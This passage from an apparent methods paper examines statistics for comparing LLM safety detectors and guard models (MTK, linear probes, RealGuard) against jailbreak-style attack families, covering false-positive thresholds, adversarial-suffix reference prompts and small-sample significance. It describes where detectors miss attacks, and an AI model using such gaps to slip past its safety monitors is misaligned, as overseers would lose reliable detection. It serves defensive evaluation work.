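The effect of the concept is better supported, partly because a further experiment helps explain it. Each concept covers four to six kinds of conversation. When a probe was trained and tested on the same kind of generated conversation, the median *m* was between 7 and 11 examples for every concept. When it was trained on a mixture of all the kinds, the median was 8 for high-stakes situations, 18 for harmful replies and 117 for instruction following. High-stakes examples of one kind helped the probe recognise the others, while instruction-following examples often did not. The concepts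 ranked in the same order on human-written and other existing data. Checkervarty estimates that this difference in how well examples of one kind help with others accounts for 79% of the gap between instruction following and the other concepts on generated data, and 66% on existing data.

Even so, there are only three concepts. That is enough to show that the amount of training data a probe needs can vary greatly from concept to concept, but not to predict how much a fourth would need. Only one of the three, harmful replies, is close to what most safety detectors look for.

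### False-positive budgets and reference prompts

The permitted false-positive rate can also reverse a comparison. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, which relies on a bank of reference prompts, and a linear probe on four protected models. Their mean recall over twelve attack families, in percent, was:

| Protected model | MTK at 1% | Probe at 1% | MTK at 5% | Probe at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
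| Llama-2 | 12.5 | 36.3 | 57.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3 | 17.4 | 41.6 | 74.2 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 16.0 | 28.6 | 60.8 | 50.6 |
| Vicuna | 36.9 | 18.8 | 55.4 | 40.3 |

On Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK leads at a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, and the probe leads at 1%. The probe leads at both rates on Llama-2, and MTK leads at both on Vicuna. A company's choice of detector for Llama-3 would therefore depend on how many false alarms it can tolerate.

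When a claim is about other models, each protected model counts as one observation. The interaction contrast, MTK's lead at the 5% limit minus its lead at the 1% limit, is 10.3 points on Llama-2, 30.1 on Llama-3, 22.8 on Mistral and −3.0 on Vicuna. The mean is 15 points, but a one-sample t-test on the four values gives p = 0.13. These results are not enough to predict that a stricter limit would favour the probe on a fifth model.

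The detectors also sometimes operated at different false-positive rates. On Mistral, at the nominal 5% limit, MTK flagged 4.8% of the benign test prompts and the probe flagged 2.8%, so some of MTK's 10-point lead may come from its looser threshold. The discrepancy was much larger when Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, instead of real user prompts. At a nominal 5%, MTK then flagged 23.6% of benign user prompts on Llama-2 and GradSafe flagged 7.8%. Because recall is not directly comparable at such different false-positive rates, evaluators should report the measured rate next to every recall.

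The reference prompts also add variation. The released version of MTK comes with a seed for each protected model, and the table uses those seeds. When Tehabsim and colleagues ran 50 seeds, the released seed gave the highest mean AUROC on Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna and the second highest on Llama-2. They do not suggest a reason. A typical draw of reference prompts would probably lower MTK's scores, and its lead over the probe could shrink or disappear.

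Random redraws show that the reference prompts matter, but not which of their features do. To find out, the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts shaped like the adversarial-suffix attacks. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time and averaged over three versions of the reference bank:

| Protected model | Recall on suffix attacks, control | Recall on suffix attacks, suffix-shaped references | Mean recall on other attacks, control | Mean recall on other attacks, suffix-shaped references |
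|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The new reference prompts made MTK far better at catching suffix attacks on three of the models. They did not help on Mistral, where recall on the other eleven attack families fell by 32 points. Reference data that improve a detector on one model can therefore make it much worse on another.

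A full factorial comparison would test every combination of detector, protected model and permitted false-positive rate, and repeat each combination with new draws of reference prompts. The linear probe trains on the same 1,600 reference prompts that MTK uses, so each new draw could serve as a block for both detectors. Comparing them within each draw would show how often MTK keeps its lead at the 5% false-positive limit when the reference prompts change.

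## What three to five replicates can show

Retraining a detector takes a lot of compute. In *RealGuard*, one training run took 24 GPU-hours for the smallest of three guard models and 120 for the largest. Studies that retrain at all therefore often stop at three to five runs per cell, which is too few for some tests to give a significant result, whatever the scores.

### The smallest possible p-value

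Suppose all three runs of detector A score higher than all three runs of detector B. The Mann-Whitney test ranks the six scores together. If the detectors were equivalent, A's runs would be equally likely to get any three of the six ranks, which makes 20 possible arrangements. Only two are as extreme as this one, because A's runs must take either the top three ranks or the bottom three. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is the lowest the test can give with three runs of each detector. With four runs of each there are 70 arrangements, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

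The signed-rank test works on pairs, such as two detectors trained on the same sample. If the detectors were equivalent, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. Even if A wins all five, p is 2/32, or 0.0625. The same counting gives the limits for other designs:

| Test | Data | Arrangements | Most extreme | Smallest p |
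|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney | 3 runs against 3 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Mann-Whitney | 4 runs against 4 | 70 | 2 | 0.029 |
| Mann-Whitney | 5 runs against 5 | 252 | 2 | 0.008 |
| Signed-rank | 3 pairs | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Signed-rank | 5 pairs | 32 | 2 | 0.0625 |
| Signed-rank | 6 pairs | 64 | 2 | 0.031 |
| Friedman | 3 detectors, 3 blocks | 216 | 6 | 0.028 |
| Kruskal-Wallis | 3 detectors, 3 runs each | 1,680 | 6 | 0.004 |

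Three blocks are enough for a significant Friedman test of three detectors, because the blocks all rank the detectors in the same order in only six of the 216 possible sets of rankings. A signed-rank test could not then show which detectors differ, because its p-value for any pair cannot go below 0.25. Nemenyi's test would still separate the first detector from the last, since their mean ranks would be 2 apart and the critical difference is 1.91.

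Corrections for multiple tests raise the required number of runs. A sign-flip test reverses the signs of the paired differences in every possible way. An evaluator who uses it to test all 45 pairs among ten detectors needs at least eleven paired runs, matching the Wilcoxon test's minimum of eleven data sources. An unpaired permutation test would require only seven runs per detector, because 14 scores can be split into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways.

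Combining conditions lowers the smallest p-value that a permutation test can produce. In the invented grid, A and C each have three runs in each of four conditions. Shuffling the labels A and C separately within each condition gives 20⁴ = 160,000 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001. The null hypothesis is then that A and C are equivalent in all four conditions, so a small p-value does not show which conditions they differ in.

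### What the t-test gains by assuming normality

The t-test, which William Gosset published in 1908 under the name "Student", has no such lower limit. It measures the gap relative to the scatter and judges how rare that result would be by assuming that scores are normally distributed. If that assumption holds, the t-test is much more powerful in small samples. If the true gap between two detectors is 4 points and the standard deviation between runs is 2, a t-test with three runs of each finds the gap about 46% of the time, and the Mann-Whitney test never does. With four runs of each, the figures are 66% and 49%.

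*RealGuard* illustrates how much a result can depend on this assumption. It builds on GuardReasoner, an earlier guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. *RealGuard* replaces the written reasoning with a few internal states. For each of three model sizes, it compares the mean F1 of three training runs with a single score for GuardReasoner. The gains were 1.21, 1.76 and 0.96 points, with *t* statistics between 12.6 and 15.6. After Holm's correction, *p* was 0.0123 for every size.

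All nine runs beat GuardReasoner, but for any one model size, a sign-flip test on three runs would give p = 0.25. The p-value of 0.0123 is lower only because that test uses the size of the gains and assumes that they are normally distributed, which three observations are too few to check. If one training run in ten failed badly, three runs would include no failure 73% of the time, and the evaluator would then report a mean that is too high and a standard deviation that is far too low.

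Even with normal data, three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the true value extends from about half to more than six times the estimate. With five runs, it still extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The t-test allows for this by requiring a *t* of at least 4.30 with three runs, compared with 1.96 for large samples.

The mean F1 of RealGuard's largest model varies unusually little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. This mean averages three tasks (flagging harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals), whose F1 scores have standard deviations of 0.71, 0.33 and 0.17 points. If the three scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.27, and the model's p-value before correction would be 0.025 instead of 0.005. Runs that do well on one task may tend to do worse on another, or the three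 runs may have had similar means by chance. Testing the tasks separately gives p-values of 0.046, 0.083 and 0.055.

### If the rival is also retrained

*RealGuard* treats GuardReasoner's score as a fixed number. This is appropriate for deciding whether to replace an existing GuardReasoner model. Showing that one training method is better than the other also requires accounting for random variation between GuardReasoner training runs.

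Suppose GuardReasoner's score is one draw from a distribution with the same standard deviation, σ, as RealGuard's. The variance of the gap is then σ²/3 for RealGuard's mean plus σ² for GuardReasoner's single run, four times as much as before. Every *t* statistic halves, and the p-values rise to between 0.016 and 0.024. Holm's correction raises all three to 0.048, which is only just significant.

Retraining GuardReasoner three times could strengthen or weaken the evidence, depending on how much its scores vary between runs, which can't be estimated from a single score. If they varied as little as RealGuard's and the gap stayed the same, p for the smallest model would fall from 0.0062 to about 0.0009, because six runs give a better estimate of the variation than three. But if they had a standard deviation of 1 point, the largest model's 0.96-point gain would give a *t* of only about 1.7, which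 is far from significant.

Each RealGuard model also starts from the GuardReasoner model it is compared with, and the three runs for each size share that starting point. An evaluator could instead train GuardReasoner several times and start one RealGuard run from each resulting model. The two models in each pair would then share the random variation from the first stage, so the differences within pairs would measure what the second stage adds.

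### Unequal variance across training budgets

Scatter between runs often depends on the condition. Sreedhar and colleagues trained their reasoning guard model on four random subsets of the data at each of four sizes:

| Training examples | Mean F1 | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, prompts only | Standard deviation, responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
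| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The standard deviation of overall F1 fell from 0.016 with 500 examples to 0.005 with 5,000, but the whole drop came between 500 and 1,000. Nearly all of it came from classifying users' prompts, since the standard deviation for classifying responses hardly changed. Four subsets are too few to measure the drop well, and an F-test comparing the variances at 500 and 5,000 examples gives p = 0.09.

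The cause may be short training as much as a small sample. With 500 examples, five passes through the data and 32 examples per update, each model received about 78 updates. Sreedhar and colleagues report an F1 of 0.828 elsewhere for 500 examples, but they trained that model for 50 passes.

Unequal scatter distorts an analysis of variance because the method pools the variance from all cells. Suppose that two detectors have equal true F1 at both 500 and 5,000 training examples, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.5 points respectively, and that the evaluator trains each detector three times at each size. The pooled standard deviation will be about 1.2, which is too small for 500 examples and much too large for 5,000. At 500 examples, a test of the gap between the detectors with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 15%. At 5,000 examples the actual rate is 0.2%,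 and the test would miss many real differences. The interaction test is much less affected, with a false-positive rate of about 7%, because it uses both sizes equally and the pooled variance is right on average.

A Friedman test gives every block the same weight, however noisy its scores, so ranking the scores does not solve the problem. If each training budget is a block and detector A's true lead is 1 point at both budgets, the means of three runs rank the detectors correctly 99% of the time with 5,000 examples but only 78% of the time with 500.

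The Mann-Whitney test can wrongly suggest that two detectors differ in average quality when one's scores vary much more than the other's. Its null hypothesis is that both sets of scores come from the same distribution, not just from distributions with the same centre. In an extreme case, B scores almost exactly 80 in each of four runs, while A's four runs scatter widely and symmetrically around 80. In 12.5% of such comparisons, all of A's runs will fall on the same side of B's, and the test will give p = 0.029 even though both detectors average about 80.

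Welch's t-test (1947) estimates each detector's variance separately, but this leaves fewer degrees of freedom than pooling. With several detectors, pooling within each training budget is a reasonable compromise. In the grid, that leaves 12 degrees of freedom per budget and requires a *t* of 2.18, compared with 2.06 for pooling all twelve cells.

### A large effect that is not significant

Two studies of defences other than detectors show how hard small samples can be to interpret. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) protect coding agents by adding written security rules to the system prompt. For a group of related threats, they compared one combined set of rules written by a model with rules written for each threat and then joined, both within the same space. They tested both approaches on six language models, which gave six pairs.

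Joining the separate rules worked better on five of the six models. The signed-rank test gave p = 0.094, and the rank-biserial correlation, a measure of effect size, was 0.81. This correlation is the rank sum for wins minus the rank sum for losses, divided by the total of the two, here (19 − 2)/21. Its maximum is 1, and Wu and colleagues call values of 0.5 or more large.

With six pairs, one loss is enough to rule out significance. Here the loss had the second-smallest difference, but p would have been 0.0625 even if it had had the smallest. The large correlation is weak evidence too. If the two methods were equivalent, a "large" correlation (at least 0.5 in either direction) would appear by chance 31% of the time, in 20 of the 64 equally likely patterns of signs.

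Ties make the limit stricter. In another analysis, Wu and colleagues compared their defence with existing ones on eight families of malware, using a significance threshold of 0.01 after correcting for five comparisons. The smallest possible p-value with eight pairs is 0.0078, but the test drops any family on which both defences score the same, and with seven pairs the smallest is 0.016. A single tie therefore makes significance impossible. In eleven comparisons, their defence did better on every family that wasn't tied but still missed the threshold.

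### Two significant results among eighteen

In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) tested their safety harness, which wraps a language model in safety instructions, pattern-matching rules and an output filter. In their largest comparison, they ran six models on 300 items, but only once per condition. The harness reduced the rate of unsafe answers to attacks from 12.9% to 7.1% on one model (p = 0.035) and from 10.2% to 3.6% on another (p = 0.036).

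These were the only significant results among 18 paired tests, none corrected for multiple comparisons. If the harness had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least two results below 0.05 would be up to 23%. Holm's correction would require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0028, but it was 0.035.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the pattern across models, since the two significant reductions occurred on the two models with the highest unsafe rates without the harness. That pattern is plausible because those models have the most room to improve, but the researchers use the same single run without the harness to rank each model and to measure its reduction. A model that happened to give more unsafe answers than usual in that run would look weak and would also seem to improve when tested again. Repeating the run and using one repetition to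 rank the models and another to measure the reduction would remove this bias.

### Power for interactions

Estimating an interaction takes far more data than estimating an overall difference. With two detectors in two conditions, as in the grid, the interaction has twice the standard error of the overall difference between detectors, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many runs. Detecting it with the same power can take many more.

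Power depends on the effect divided by its standard error. Suppose A leads by 2.5 points on human-written data and 1.5 points on synthetic data. Its overall lead is 2 points, and the interaction is 1 point, half as large. With the same runs, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the overall lead, but it would have to be half that of the overall lead to give the same power. The evaluator therefore needs to reduce it by a factor of 4, which takes 4² = 16 times as many runs.

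Suppose we compare detectors A and B in the grid, with two training budgets and a standard deviation of 2 points. About four runs per cell give 80% power to detect an overall lead of 2 points. Detecting an interaction of 1 point with the same power takes about 63 runs per cell, or 504 runs for the two detectors. At 24 GPU-hours per run, the figure for RealGuard's smallest model, those 504 runs would take about 12,000 GPU-hours.

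Some interactions are easier to detect. If A leads by 4 points in one condition and trails by 4 in the other, its overall lead is zero and the interaction is 8 points. Three runs per cell can reveal large crossovers but not modest changes in a lead. For an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting them with the grid's 36 runs, the overall difference between two detectors must be at least about 2.4 points, its interaction with the data source at least 4.8 points, and the change in that interaction between training budgets at least 9.5 points.

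### Why significant estimates tend to be too large

Significant estimates from a low-powered study are usually exaggerated. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes this problem. Suppose the true interaction between two detectors and the data source is 1 point, and an evaluator measures it with the grid's design, which gives a standard error of 1.63 points. The estimate must be at least about 3.4 points to be significant, so nearly every significant result will be more than three times too large.

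The power here is about 9%. Among studies that find a significant interaction, the average estimate would be about 3.8 points, and about 6% of the estimates would have the wrong sign, so that A's lead would appear to grow where it really shrinks. With 63 runs per cell, the average significant estimate would be only about 1.1 times the true value.

This happens even when researchers are honest, if they put significant results in the abstract and the others in an appendix. Estimates from few replicates are also unstable without such selection. For example, Leong's estimate of an interaction's share changed when the study went from 5 seeds to 20. The estimate of the grid's interaction between A, B and the source is much more reliable, because at 10.5 points it is more than six times its standard error.

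### More runs or more prompts

The simplest remedy is to spend the budget on reducing the largest source of variation. When runs vary by 2 points, training a detector again helps more than adding prompts to a test set that already has thousands. For RealGuard's largest model, however, the test sets contribute more error than the runs. Its three runs leave a standard error of only 0.07 points in mean F1, while its test sets, with about 13,500 items in total, leave a sampling error of roughly 0.26 points in mean accuracy over the three tasks. Testing both guard models on the same items cancels some of this error, but further runs of RealGuard would add little confidence about new prompts.

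An evaluator can use the results so far to decide whether to add more runs. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing this with language models that write software. It starts with a minimum number of runs and adds one at a time until the confidence interval for the mean is narrower than a preset width or the runs reach a token limit. These runs are repeated generations from one model, which take far less compute than retraining, but the same rule could apply to training runs.

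Stopping once the interval reaches a preset width works only if the minimum number of runs is large enough. The standard deviation of three runs is less than half the true value in about 22% of cases. The interval is then too narrow, and the procedure stops too early. Stopping at a preset width is still much better than adding runs until a difference becomes significant, which raises the false positive rate.

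### Pairing and pooling

Pairing runs by seed helps only if sharing a seed makes the two classifiers' scores rise and fall together. Classifiers with different architectures will use the same random numbers in different ways, so giving both seed 1 may not have this effect. Training both on the same sample of examples, in the same order, is more likely to.

Pairing helps only if it reduces the variance enough to make up for the lost degrees of freedom. With three runs of each detector, an unpaired t-test has four degrees of freedom and a paired one has two, which raises the required *t* from 2.78 to 4.30. The paired interval is narrower on average only if the correlation between the detectors' scores is above about 0.5, or about 0.3 with five runs. An evaluator should choose between the two analyses before seeing the scores, because picking whichever gives the smaller p-value adds false positives.

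Pooling the variance across cells makes better use of the existing runs. If RealGuard's three model sizes have the same true standard deviation, their nine runs give a single estimate of it, 0.17 points, with six degrees of freedom. The p-value for the largest model then falls from 0.005 to below 0.0001, even though the pooled standard deviation is higher than that model's own. Assuming equal variance is reasonable for similar models trained on the same amount of data, but it would have been a poor assumption for Sreedhar's models trained on 500 and 1,000 examples.

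Hierarchical Bayesian models treat the cells' effects, and if necessary their standard deviations, as draws from common distributions. This counteracts exaggeration by pulling extreme estimates towards the average. For example, if the evaluator expects interactions to vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, an estimate of 3.8 points with a standard error of 1.63 shrinks by 40%, to 2.3 points.

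With few cells, however, the data can hardly show how much interactions vary, so the estimate depends on how much variation the evaluator assumed. If the evaluator expects a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate shrinks only to 3.4. Reporting the result under two or three assumptions would let readers see how much the choice matters.

### Intervals for small samples

Bootstrap intervals are a poor choice for three runs. Drawing three scores with replacement gives 27 equally likely resamples, and one of them (3.7%) consists of the lowest score three times. Because 3.7% is more than 2.5%, the 95% interval extends from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores vary symmetrically around the true mean, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. With five runs, the coverage can't exceed 94%.

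The bootstrap also performs badly on larger samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items to find which intervals and tests match their stated error rates. On paired yes-or-no scores, no bootstrap interval reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, whereas Ortin's procedure uses them whenever the scores do not look normal.

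For paired yes-or-no scores, Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's interval, which slightly adjusts the counts before applying the usual formula. For scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends calculating a t-interval on the log-odds and converting it back, which keeps the interval from going above 1. The free software package evalstats chooses among these methods automatically.

These recommendations suit a small set of test prompts better than a few training runs. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and Arawjo leaves validating the package's intervals for repeated runs to future work. For three to five training runs, the t-interval is probably still the best default, provided the evaluator also reports every run's score so that readers can spot a failed run.

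### Simulating the experiment first

An evaluator can find out most of this by simulation before training anything. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, assume a standard deviation between runs, and use both to generate artificial scores for every planned cell. They then run the planned analysis on those scores, including any correction for multiple tests and any rule for excluding failed runs. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the share of significant results estimates the power, and comparing the average significant estimate with the chosen difference shows how exaggerated significant estimates are likely to be. Repeating the simulation with no true difference gives the false positive rate.

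The least reliable input to the power calculation is the assumed standard deviation, which usually comes from a pilot of a few runs. In the grid's design, a 4-point interaction between two detectors needs about four runs per cell for 80% power if the standard deviation is 2 points, and about sixteen if it is 4 points. A three-run pilot can easily misestimate the standard deviation by a factor of two, so the evaluator should simulate several values and plan for one near the top of the plausible range.
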